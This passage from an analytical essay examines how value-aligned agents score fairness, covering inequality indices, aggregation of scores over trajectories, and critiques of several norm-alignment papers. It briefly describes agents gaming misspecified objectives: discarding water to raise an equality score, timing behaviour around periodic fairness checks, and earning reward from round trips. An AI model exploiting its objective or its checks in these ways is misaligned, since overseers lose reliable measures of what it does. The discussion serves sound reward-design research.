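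The principle doesn't determine how much each transfer counts. Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, compares the incomes (10, 20, 25, 45, 50) and (15, 15, 25, 40, 55). In the second list, the poorest person has gained 5 from the next poorest, and the richest has gained 5 from the next richest. The Gini index weights incomes by rank, so the two changes cancel and the index is 0.28 for both lists. Maximin ranks the second list higher. Subramanian proposes an index that also counts how far the richest person is above the mean, and it ranks the first list higher.

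*Scale invariance* means that multiplying every amount by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. This is convenient, since switching from litres to gallons shouldn't change how fair a village is. But it also means that 2 / 4 litres is as unequal as 200 / 400, even though people may die in the first case. Cowell describes an alternative, *translation independence*, which leaves inequality unchanged when everyone gains or loses the same amount, so 2 / 4 is as unequal as 200 / 202. Cowell remarks that scale invariance may seem less attractive when comparing societies at different stages of economic growth.

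Then there is *levelling down*, which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Cutting (3, 5, 7, 9) to (3, 3, 3, 3) destroys half of the total. The Gini and Atkinson indices record this as a move to perfect equality, maximin is indifferent, and Nash welfare falls from 945 to 81. (A common refinement of maximin, called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-smallest amounts, then the third, and so on. It would reject the cut.)

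| | Richer-to-poorer transfer | Doubling every amount | Levelling down to the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | Better | No change | Better |
| Atkinson index (ε > 0) | Better | No change | Better |
| Maximin | Better only if the smallest amount rises | Better | No change |
| Nash welfare | Better | Better | Worse |

Nash welfare is a product, so it is 0 if any village has nothing. When three villages start with nothing, the score stays at 0 after the first two deliveries, so a planner can't use it to choose where the truck should go first.

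### Is levelling down a reason to reject an index?

Cowell's figures for the United States are a real example of this conflict. Between 1974 and 2004, the average household income of every fifth of the population rose after inflation, by 10.1% in the bottom fifth and by 58.6% in the top fifth. The Gini index also rose, from 0.395 to 0.466. An agent that scored states by 1 − G alone would prefer the 1974 distribution, even though every fifth had a lower average income then.

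Philosophers have debated whether this discredits equality as a value. Parfit (1997) imagines a community in which everyone could be equally well off or equally badly off. Under a principle that treats only inequality as bad, the second is no worse. The principle also implies that levelling down is an improvement in at least one respect, and critics ask how anything can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Temkin credits Parfit with naming this the Levelling Down Objection in a 1991 lecture, although opponents of egalitarianism had used the argument long before. Some philosophers moved to *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, which never favours levelling down. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. An egalitarian can hold that (2, 2, 2, 2) is better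 in terms of equality but still much worse overall.

This reply seems right for f_v too, provided that equality is one of several scores. It is acceptable for an equality function to score (2, 2, 2, 2) higher if another function measures how much people have. But if an agent looks for the best plan using the equality score alone, throwing water away may be the quickest way to raise that score.

A designer who wants a single number can multiply 1 − G by the mean. For four people this works out as

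μ(1 − G) = (7x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄) / 16,

with the amounts in order from smallest to largest. It gives 2 for the first allocation and 4.75 for the second. Weighted sums like this, with the largest weights on the smallest amounts, are known as generalised Gini welfare functions. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several earlier papers that use them to train agents, including one on traffic control. The weights 7, 5, 3 and 1 come from the Gini formula, and a designer would still have to argue that a litre for the poorest village is worth seven times a litre for the richest.

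### When indices must agree, and when they can't

Some comparisons don't depend on which index is used. A *Lorenz curve* plots the share of the total held by the poorest quarter of people, the poorest half, and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and inequality makes the curve sag below it.

Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, restate Atkinson's result for different divisions of the same total income. It covers every welfare function that adds up the same function u of each person's income, where u always rises with income but rises less steeply the more a person already has. All these welfare functions prefer one division to another exactly when its Lorenz curve is higher. Cowell adds that every inequality index obeying the transfer principle then ranks the two divisions in the same order. According to Aaberge (2017), Atkinson's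 paper changed how economists think about measuring inequality, and Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

If the Lorenz curves of two distributions cross, inequality measures can disagree about which distribution is more equal. This can happen, for example, when four villages could share 16 loads of water either as (1, 5, 5, 5) or as (2, 2, 6, 6).

| Share of the total held by | (1, 5, 5, 5) | (2, 2, 6, 6) |
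|---|---|---|
| Poorest village | 6% | 13% |
| Poorest two | 38% | 25% |
| Poorest three | 69% | 63% |

The second curve starts higher and then drops below the first. The first division scores better on the Gini index, where lower means more equal, with 0.19 against 0.25. The second scores better on maximin, with a smallest amount of 2 against 1, and on Nash welfare, with a product of 144 against 125. On the Atkinson index, the first scores better if ε is below about 0.25 and the second if it is above. People who disagree about ε here disagree about whether it is worse to leave one village with very little or two villages with slightly more.

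The differences can be much harder to see than this. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives two lists of six incomes, in thousands of dollars: (4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16) and (3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16). The Gini index is 0.282 for the first and 0.280 for the second, while the Atkinson index with ε = 1 is 0.127 and 0.132. Lower values mean more equality, so the second list is more equal by the Gini index but less equal by the Atkinson index. A planner that always chooses the plan with the higher score would act on differences this small.

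With only two villages, the Lorenz curves can't cross, because each has a single point between its ends. The truck ratio and the Gini index therefore rank all two-village states in the same order, and the choice between them affects only the distances. The larger version of the problem has four villages, so there the choice of index can change the ranking. A cautious designer could avoid depending on an index by using the Lorenz curves directly as a preorder, but the agent then couldn't rank states whose curves cross against each other.

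### Four "equalities" in a prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues used a simulated prisoner's dilemma to test how much the definition matters. Two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect. The simulated version has three tax norms. Under the first, there is no tax and each player keeps everything. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The proportional tax takes a third of every gain. Nobody receives the tax money.

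| Gains of α, β | No tax | Incremental tax | Proportional tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

With the incremental tax, mutual cooperation leaves the players no better off than mutual defection, so they no longer face a dilemma. This doesn't affect the simulation, because the players choose at random from their available actions.

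A state is the pair of accumulated gains, x for α and y for β, and a round changes it to x′ and y′. Sierra and colleagues offer four formulas for how much α prefers the new state with respect to "equality":

1. More equal states are better: |x − y| / max{x, y} − |x′ − y′| / max{x′, y′}.
2. More equal states are better, but only if α's own gain is not lower: (1 − |x′ − y′| / max{x′, y′}) × (x′ − x) / max{x, x′}.
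3. A higher gain for α is better, but only if equality is not lower: ½(x′ − x) / max{x, x′} − ½(y′ − y) / max{y, y′}.
4. A higher gain for α is better, regardless of equality: (x′ − x) / max{x, x′}.

Suppose both players have 6 and there is no tax. The formulas then grade the four possible rounds as follows.

| New state | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | Formula 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 12 (both cooperate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
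| 6 / 15 (β exploits α) | −0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 15 / 6 (α exploits β) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 9 / 9 (both defect) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the third row, α exploits a cooperating partner and destroys perfect equality. Only formula 1 gives this a negative grade, while formulas 2 and 3 give positive ones. Formula 3's grade directly contradicts its verbal description, since equality has fallen and α still prefers the result. Formula 2 can never be negative in this game, because accumulated gains never shrink.

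For each combination of formula and behaviour, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and averaged α's preference over all rounds. In the results table, N stands for no tax, I for the incremental tax and P for the proportional tax.

| α's play | β's play | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | Formula 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Random | I > N = P | All tie | All tie | N > P > I |
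| Defects | Random | I > N = P | All tie | All tie | N = I > P |
| Random | Cooperates | I > N = P | All tie | All tie | All tie |
| Random | Defects | I > N = P | I > N = P | I > N = P | N = I > P |
| Random | Random | All tie | All tie | All tie | All tie |

(The printed entry for formula 4 in the second row contains a stray symbol, and N = I > P is the likely reading.)

When α always cooperates, the incremental tax ranks first under formula 1 and last under formula 4. Two agents that define "equality" by these different formulas would therefore give a legislator opposite answers about how well that tax promotes it.

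The proportional tax ties with no tax under formula 1 because the formula is scale-invariant. If both players start with nothing, a tax of one third multiplies every accumulated gain by 2/3, and

|⅔x − ⅔y| / max{⅔x, ⅔y} = |x − y| / max{x, y}.

Suppose β defects in five of the ten rounds while α keeps cooperating. The totals for α and β are 30 / 75 without tax and 20 / 50 with the proportional tax, so α has 40% of what β has in both cases. With the incremental tax the totals are 15 / 35, and α has 43%. That difference is the winning norm's whole advantage, about 0.003 per round over ten rounds. Formula 1 rewards levelling down here, because the incremental tax leaves both players with half or less of what they would have had without tax. Under maximin or Nash welfare, the incremental tax would rank last of the three.

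Some reported results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. Sierra and colleagues explain the ties in the last row by saying that random play leads to an egalitarian society, so no norm can improve on it. Random play is egalitarian on average over many games, but formula 1 applies within each game, where one player usually comes out ahead. Suppose α exploits β three times, β exploits α twice, both cooperate three times and both defect twice. α and β then total 51 and 42 without tax, a ratio of 0.82, and 27 and 23 with the incremental tax, a ratio of 0.85. The incremental tax should therefore win here too, by about the same margin as when α always cooperates.

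Formula 4 is also scale-invariant, so no tax and the proportional tax should tie under it whenever the players start with nothing, but their results differ in three of the five rows. Positive starting balances could explain this, but they would also separate the two norms when β always cooperates, and there the results are tied. Sierra and colleagues don't state the starting balances. The opposite rankings in the first row still show that definitions matter in principle, but the exact orderings are less reliable.

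### Is personal gain a kind of equality?

Sierra and colleagues include formula 4 because equality may mean different things to different people. This is reasonable when modelling a real population, because some people say "equality" when they mean their own advantage, and a model that excludes them will predict their behaviour badly.

Even so, formula 4 leaves out what β has, so it doesn't describe equality. It fits none of the senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of which compare how people fare or how others treat them. It also fails symmetry, the least controversial property of an inequality index, because swapping the two players' gains changes the grade. Formulas 2 and 3 also fail symmetry and look more like mixtures of equality and self-interest. Only formula 1 measures equality alone.

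The model could represent the selfish player more clearly by keeping formula 1 as the meaning of equality and setting that player's weight on equality to 0. People could then disagree about how much equality matters while agreeing on what the word means. But under formula 4, the owner of a purely selfish agent could truthfully report that it is well aligned with "equality".

### Agents that look after the worst-off

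Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built agents called RAWL·E around the maximin rule. Four agents on a grid collect berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. An agent's well-being is roughly how long it has left to live, given its health and the berries in its bag. In the "capabilities" scenario, short agents can see only berries on the ground, and tall agents only those in trees. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

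The agents learn by reinforcement learning. Besides the ordinary rewards for finding and eating berries, a RAWL·E agent receives a reward F after each action:

- F = +ξ if the lowest well-being in the group has risen
- F = 0 if it hasn't changed
- F = −ξ if it has fallen

This ξ is a fixed number, unrelated to Atkinson's. Woodgate and colleagues compare the positive reward to happiness from helping others and the negative one to guilt. In the experiments, ξ is 0.4, and they changed the last condition so that an agent loses 0.4 if it could have raised the lowest well-being but chose another action. The penalty therefore depends on which actions were available as well as on the states before and after.

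The formula also ignores the size of the change, so agents can earn reward from a round trip, as they could under formula 4 if gains could fall. For example, two small rises in the lowest well-being followed by one large fall back to the start add up to +0.4. Rewarding the amount by which the lowest well-being changes would avoid this.

Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E with baseline agents that lacked the maximin reward but still received some reward for throwing berries. They ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

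| Average result | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
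| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

The improvements in the lowest well-being and in the Gini index of well-being are large and statistically significant. The differences in berries eaten, both in total and by the agent who ate least, are not significant, and Woodgate and colleagues describe the effect on survival as negligible. RAWL·E agents also threw berries more often. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. One norm that emerged was for an agent to throw a berry if it is healthy, has a medium supply and sees a neighbour doing badly.

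The comparison is flawed because Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1.0 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing at 0.5. They wanted to keep the extra maximin reward from giving these agents an obvious advantage, but the change made throwing more attractive relative to eating even without that reward. Some of the extra generosity may come from this change. The printed settings also look wrong. An agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so nobody could starve within 50 steps, yet the average episode ended before then because all the agents had died.

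The experiment can't show that maximin is a better formula than the others, because no group of agents used a reward based on the Gini index, Nash welfare or total well-being. The formulas would also mostly reward the same actions in these scenarios. A healthy agent with spare berries can help a weak one with little loss to itself, which raises the lowest well-being and lowers the Gini index. A harder test would include an agent that needs ten berries to gain what another gains from one, so that helping the worst-off lowers total well-being.

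## How do the scores of states become the score of a plan?

Whichever formula a designer picks for f_v, each plan ends up with a list of numbers, and which plan wins can depend on the aggregation function. Suppose three plans produce the following equity scores over four days:

- A: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
- B: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9
- C: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8

Plan A is mediocre throughout. B is good apart from one terrible day, and C starts badly but keeps improving.

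| Rule | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 1.72 | 2.45 | 1.63 | B |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Final state | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean change | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | C |

The discounted sum here counts the first day in full. The mean change is the average of the three differences between consecutive days. Each plan comes first under at least one rule, so people who agree on every day's score can still disagree about which plan is best.

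### What each rule assumes

Under the mean, a good day fully compensates for an equally bad one, whenever the two occur, so B's three good days outweigh its bad third day. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the mean because their agent has no fixed end date, and the mean makes the length of a trajectory irrelevant. With a plain sum, a worse plan could score higher by lasting longer. But over an endless run, no finite period affects the mean. If equity is 0 for the first hundred days and 1 on every day after that, the long-run mean is 1.

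The discounted sum gives less weight to people affected later. With γ = 0.9 per day, a day one week from now counts for less than half as much as today. Sierra and colleagues mention that states in the distant future might instead deserve more weight than those in the near future.

Taking the minimum applies the maximin rule to days instead of people. It suits the view that no number of good days can make up for a terrible one, which is plausible for safety or basic needs. However, it ignores every day except the worst. Once B has fallen to 0.1 on day 3, a recovery on day 4 can't raise the plan's score. If every plan starts from a state that scores 0.2, no plan can score higher than 0.2, so a designer may want to leave the starting state out.

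Other rules fall between the mean and the minimum. One is to apply Atkinson's ξ to days, with ε now expressing aversion to bad days. At ε = 1, B still beats A, by 0.52 to 0.50. A scores higher when ε is above about 1.1.

Montes and Sierra score only the final state in their tax society, which implies that the outcome makes up for anything that happened on the way. They mention the average and the minimum of the scores over all visited states as alternatives. Under the final-state rule, the stopping day matters a great deal. If the three plans ended a day earlier, their scores would be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, and B would drop from first place to last.

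The mean change rewards improvement regardless of the level. This has some appeal when judging, for example, a government that inherited a bad situation.

### Does it matter whether things get better or worse?

If C's days came in reverse order, as 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, its mean and minimum would stay the same. Its discounted sum would rise from 1.63 to 1.81, so that rule gives the decline a higher score than the improvement, while the final state and the mean change give it a lower one.

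Philosophers have discussed this question about whole lives. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) examines the "shape of a life hypothesis", which holds roughly that a life is better if well-being rises over time than if it falls. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One goes from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement, and the other from a blissful childhood to misery in old age. He thinks most people would consider the first life better. He argues that if well-being added up, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower the total a life could reach, but readers of a biography don't conclude this from the first few chapters.

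A defender of adding up could reply that people secretly assume the joys and sorrows of later life are more intense. Velleman doubts it, because people asked to explain their preference would probably point to the trend itself. He also rejects the idea that later years carry more weight. A politician who knew only that he would have ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, would probably not care which, but he would care whether the success came at the end of a long climb or before a collapse.

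Another of Velleman's examples is a problem for all five rules. Someone has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happy ones, either because the marriage matures or because a second marriage goes well. Each moment could be as good in one version as in the other, yet Velleman thinks the first version may be the better life, because the bad years led to the good ones. If he is right, no aggregation function can score lives correctly, since both versions produce the same list of numbers. The same problem would arise for any value that depends on history.

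### Can experiments settle the choice?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, trained simulated agents with the same rewards but different aggregation functions. In a task that involved landing a spacecraft on the moon, agents trained on the discounted sum of rewards descended smoothly. Those trained on the discounted maximum fired their engines aggressively and risked crashing, and those trained on the minimum descended cautiously.

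A fourth version subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, and its agents stayed in the air until the mission ended. A successful landing brings a large positive reward and a failed one a large negative reward, so the agents avoided both extremes by not landing. Sierra and colleagues also raise the option of rewarding steadiness, but an agent strongly penalized for fluctuations in equity might likewise keep a bad distribution stable instead of repairing it.

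These experiments show that the aggregation function changes behaviour, but they can't show which function is right. Mathematical problems are a better test because their answers are known. A *process reward model* is a program that scores each step of a mathematical solution, usually one written by a language model. Researchers combine the step scores to choose among several solutions, then check whether the chosen solution's final answer is correct.

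Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Multiplying the scores or taking the minimum works well if each score is the probability that its step is correct. If each score is instead a forecast of whether the solution will reach the right answer, using the last score works better, because it already reflects the earlier steps. f_v and the expected-return function differ in the same way. If a designer mistakenly added up expected returns along a trajectory, day 4's equity would count four times, once in the forecast from each day.

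The choice of rule often makes little difference. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last score with the product of the scores as ways to choose among eight solutions from each of three language models. The average accuracy is 40.7% with the last score and 40.6% with the product for the first model, 24.7% and 23.7% for the second, and 42.1% with both for the third. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean so that one very low step score lowers the score of the whole solution, and reports that this rule did best or nearly best among five.

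*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum score rather than the mean, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. It does so even though the mean did slightly better when checked against an answer key. The same reasoning may carry over to safety, where one accident can ruin an otherwise careful journey. It carries over less well to fairness, because an unfair distribution on one day doesn't make the previous day's distribution unfair.

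### Why changes cancel out

The mean change has a weakness that a short derivation makes clear. Suppose the preference for s′ over s is the difference between their scores, Prf_v(s, s′) = f_v(s′) − f_v(s). Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the preferences then add up to

[f_v(s₁) − f_v(s₀)] + [f_v(s₂) − f_v(s₁)] + … + [f_v(sₙ) − f_v(sₙ₋₁)] = f_v(sₙ) − f_v(s₀).

When we add up the changes in score from each state to the next, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum. Dividing it by the number of steps, n, gives the mean change, which depends only on the first score, the last score and n.

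B's terrible day does not affect its mean change, because the fall of 0.8 and the recovery of 0.8 cancel. Four days at 0.1 and four days at 0.9 also both have a mean change of 0, so an agent that keeps a village in permanent shortage scores as well as one that keeps it well supplied.

When an agent chooses between plans, they all start from its current state, so the mean change ranks plans of equal length in the same order as the final state does. The two rules disagree in the table only because A, B and C start from different scores. When lengths differ, the mean change penalises maintaining an improvement. C gains 0.20 per step, but if the agent then keeps equity at 0.8 for three more days, the average falls to 0.10.

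Discounting the changes brings the middle back. If γ is below 1, the discounted sum of changes works out as

−f_v(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [ f_v(s₁) + γf_v(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²f_v(sₙ₋₁) ] + γⁿ⁻¹f_v(sₙ).

If a plan never ends and its scores are bounded, the last term goes to zero. Plans that start in the same state then rank exactly as they would by the discounted sum of their state scores, so the designer can just score the states directly.

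A designer who cares about the trend can fit a straight line through the scores and use its slope as the plan's score. For four days with scores f₁ to f₄, the slope is [3(f₄ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂)] / 10. This gives 0 for A, −0.08 for B and 0.20 for C, so B's bad day now affects its score.

### Scoring norms by average change

For Sierra and colleagues, a norm's *degree of alignment* with a value is the average preference over all the transitions in the trajectories it allows:

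Algn = Σ_p Σ_d Prf_v(p_I[d], p_F[d]) / Σ_p length(p).

Here p runs over the trajectories and d over the transitions in each, while p_I[d] and p_F[d] are the states before and after transition d. A positive result means that the norm tends to move the world towards preferred states. Since there may be too many trajectories to list, they propose a *Monte Carlo* estimate from a random sample. They take x trajectories of a fixed length l, add up all the preferences and divide by x × l. In their prisoner's dilemma, each estimate averages 200,000 transitions, taken from 20,000 ten-round games.

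The first formula for equality uses the differences between successive state scores, so the intermediate scores cancel when the differences are summed. Only the first and last states of each game affect the result, however unequal the eight or nine rounds in between are. The other three formulas don't reduce to the first and last states.

Barez and Torr present almost the same measure, with one difference. They first average the preferences within each trajectory, then average over trajectories:

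D = (1/|P|) × Σ_p (1/|p|) × Σ_d Prf_v(p_I[d], p_F[d]),

where |P| is the number of trajectories and |p| is the length of trajectory p. When all trajectories have the same length, as in the Monte Carlo estimate, the two measures agree. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose one trajectory consists of a single step with preference −1, and another consists of nine steps with preference 0. Pooling the transitions gives −1/10 = −0.1. Averaging per trajectory gives (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5.

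The difference matters for safety because disasters tend to cut trajectories short. Pooling gives a car that crashes immediately only a tenth of the weight in this example, even if half of all journeys end that way. Averaging per trajectory makes more sense for predicting how a typical journey will go, while pooling makes more sense for predicting the average moment of an agent that will repeat the task many times.

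### The driving example

Barez and Torr apply this measure to their car example, for which they give three transition probabilities:

- Driving slowly when safe keeps the car safe with probability 0.9.
- Driving fast when safe makes it unsafe with probability 0.8.
- Driving fast when unsafe causes an accident with probability 0.6.

They compare two norms, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". Under the slow norm, the car they consider stays safe, so its preferences never change and the alignment with safety is 0. Under the fast norm, the car can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and from there to an accident (−0.4). They count four possible trajectories and report an average change of about −0.22, so the slow norm is better aligned with safety.

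Barez and Torr don't give enough data to reproduce −0.22. The only trajectory they write out for the fast norm averages −0.3, and they don't list the other three. They also don't specify what happens with the remaining probability, or what the norm requires once the car is unsafe.

A natural guess is that the car always drives fast, makes two moves, and stays in its current state whenever the listed transition doesn't occur. These assumptions produce exactly four trajectories.

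| Trajectory | Mean change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe | 0 | 4% |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | −0.1 | 16% |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | −0.1 | 32% |
| Safe, unsafe, accident | −0.3 | 48% |

With equal weights, the average is −0.125, and with the probabilities as weights, it is −0.192. Other choices come closer, such as using four trajectories: safe to unsafe, safe to unsafe to accident, and two versions of the second with an extra step in either the safe or the unsafe state. Pooling their nine transitions gives −2.0/9 = −0.222, and averaging per trajectory gives −0.225. But the example gives no reason to choose these four.

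The 0 for the slow norm is also questionable, because Barez and Torr leave out the 10% of cases in which driving slowly fails to keep the car safe. If the car becomes unsafe in those cases, the expected change in the first step is −0.02 under the slow norm and −0.16 under the fast norm, so the slow norm would still look better, but not perfect.

(There is a slip in the signs as well. One definition makes a positive number mean that the first state is preferable, in which case the −0.2 would favour becoming unsafe. The example clearly intends the opposite.)

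A bigger problem is that a wrecked car that stays wrecked gets 0, the same as a car that is always safe. If the trajectory from safe to unsafe to accident continues with eight more steps in the accident state, its average rises from −0.3 to −0.06, and each further step raises it again. If the three states instead had scores of 0, −0.2 and −0.6, the same eight steps would lower the average from −0.27 to −0.51, and each further step would lower it again.

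Barez and Torr concede several limits. They assume deterministic transitions, which is hard to reconcile with the probabilities in their own example, and they accept that real environments may be neither deterministic nor Markov. They also note that listing all trajectories isn't feasible in a large model. The result can depend on whether one combines different people's preferences in a utilitarian or an egalitarian way, and the measure doesn't account for how sure people are of their preferences. It also can't track changes in norms and values.

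### Which trajectories count, and for how much?

Sierra and colleagues give every trajectory the same weight and describe this as assuming that all transitions are equally probable. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, because norms make some states more likely than others and agents rarely choose at random. Weighting trajectories equally is also not quite the same as assuming that transitions are equally probable. Suppose a left turn leads to one possible trajectory and a right turn leads to three. Equal weights for trajectories give the left turn a weight of 1/4, while equal probabilities for transitions give it 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, both methods give the same result, because the players have the same number of options in every round.

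Equal weights also depend on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the modeller divides "accident" into three kinds of accident, there are three times as many trajectories with an accident at the end, and the norm looks worse even though driving is no more dangerous. Weighting by probability avoids this, because the three kinds share the original probability. The score of a plan is then

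score(plan) = Σ_p P(p) × agg(f_v(s₀), …, f_v(sₙ)),

where P(p) is the probability that the plan produces trajectory p, and s₀ to sₙ are the states in it. The price is that somebody has to estimate the probabilities.

The computation needed for enumeration grows quickly, since b options at each of n steps produce bⁿ trajectories. When one player in the prisoner's dilemma always makes the same move, ten rounds allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different games, so Sierra and colleagues could have computed those results exactly by enumerating the games instead of sampling 20,000. When both players choose at random, ten rounds allow about a million games, which is still manageable, but forty rounds allow more than 10²⁴.

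The accuracy of a Monte Carlo estimate depends on the number of samples, not on how many trajectories exist. For scores between −1 and 1, the standard error with x samples is at most 1/√x, which is 0.007 for 20,000 samples and 0.045 for the 500 runs that Montes and Sierra use. Searching directly for compatibility improved equality by 0.03, which is less than the 0.045 limit, although the actual error is probably much smaller.

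Sampling is less reliable for rare disasters. If one trajectory in 100,000 ends in catastrophe, a sample of 20,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. Missing the catastrophe hardly affects the mean, but a designer who wants to know the worst that could happen would not find out about it.

### Scoring without listing every trajectory

An agent can often avoid both listing and sampling. Tang and colleagues show that many aggregation functions can be computed one step at a time, working backwards from the end. For the minimum, the agent keeps the lowest score so far. For the mean, it keeps a count and a sum. For plan B, these go from (1, 0.9) to (2, 1.0), (3, 1.9) and (4, 2.8), and dividing the final sum by the count gives 0.70. In a Markov model where many trajectories pass through the same state, the agent can reuse the result for that state instead of recalculating it for each trajectory.

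Finding the plan with the highest mean score is harder when plans vary in length. Suppose an agent can finish with either one day scoring 0.6 or three days scoring 0.5 each. If the day before scored 0.9, the short ending gives the higher mean, 0.75 against 0.60, but if it scored 0, the long ending does, with 0.375 against 0.30. The best way to continue depends on what has already happened, and a bad day gives the agent a reason to prolong the plan. A discounted sum doesn't have this problem, because the past adds the same amount to the total for every possible ending.

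Chance also makes the order of calculation matter when a plan is scored by its worst state. Suppose a storm will hit on one of two days, with equal probability, and equity will be 0 on that day and 1 on the other. The expected score is 0.5 on each day, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.5. But every possible trajectory contains a day at 0, so the expected minimum is 0. The mean is 0.5 in either order. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the best reward in a trajectory took the maximum and the expectation in the wrong order, and so optimised a different quantity from the one intended.

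## Can fairness be read off a single state?

Suppose Ana and Ben take turns using a bicycle, one day each. On any given day one of them has the bicycle and the other has nothing, so the Gini index is 0.5, the highest possible for two people. After two days each has had the bicycle once, and the Gini index of their totals is 0.

If a designer scores each day's allocation as 1 − G, turn-taking and a plan in which Ana keeps the bicycle forever both score 0.5 every day. No aggregation function can separate the two plans, because both produce the same list of numbers. Scoring the running totals does separate them. Over four days, turn-taking scores 0.50, 1.00, 0.83 and 1.00, while Ana's monopoly stays at 0.50.

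The water truck example happened to avoid this problem because nobody drank the water, so the tanks kept a record of every past delivery. If the villagers used up each delivery on the day it came, both tanks would be empty every evening, and the state would no longer show which village had gone without.

### When to check a plan

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness over a sequence of decisions is often *non-Markovian*: it depends on the history as well as the present state. Their example resembles the two truck plans. A planner can split 80,000 doses of vaccine equally between two countries by sending both a shipment every month for four months. It is cheaper to supply country A for two months and then country B, but this leaves B with nothing until the third month. COVAX, the real international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, wanted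 participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

To define fairness over time, Alamdari and colleagues use a *status function* U, which takes the trajectory so far and returns one number per person, such as the days each has had the bicycle. They write τ_t for the trajectory up to step t, T for the last step, W for a function that scores one set of these numbers, and W_ex for a function that scores a whole sequence of them. They then distinguish four notions by when somebody checks:

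- *Long-term fairness* checks once, at the end: W(U(τ_T)).
- *Periodic fairness* checks every p steps: W_ex(U(τ_p), U(τ_2p), …).
- *Anytime fairness* is periodic fairness with p = 1.
- *Bounded fairness* checks whenever some condition holds, for example each time another million doses have arrived.

The table applies these to the bicycle, using letters to show whose day it is. The first three columns of numbers give the mean of 1 − G, computed on the running totals.

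| Order | Long-term | Every two days | Anytime | Squared imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2 |
| ABBA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 |
| AABB | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 8 |
| AAAA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |

Turn-taking gets a perfect score if fairness is checked every two days, but not if it is checked every day. Choosing the period therefore involves judging how long a person can reasonably be asked to wait. The agent can also use the period to work out when it won't be checked. With a check every four days, for example, AABB would score as well as ABAB.

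The last column uses another measure from the same paper. It takes the difference between each person's total and the average total on each day, adds up that person's differences over all days, and squares the result. The column shows the sum of these squares for Ana and Ben, and lower is better. ABAB does worse than ABBA because Ana is ahead after days 1 and 3 and Ben is never ahead, while in ABBA each leads once. The other columns can't show this, since a daily score of 0.83 means that somebody is ahead but doesn't identify who. Alamdari and colleagues call a rule *timepoint-first* if it scores each moment before combining the moments, as every rule in the previous section did. Such a rule can't easily account for two wrongs to different people balancing out.

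### Adding a memory to the state

A defender of state-level scores can reply that the bicycle example shows only that the designer left something out of the state. If the state includes how many days Ana is ahead, a function of that state can score turn-taking higher.
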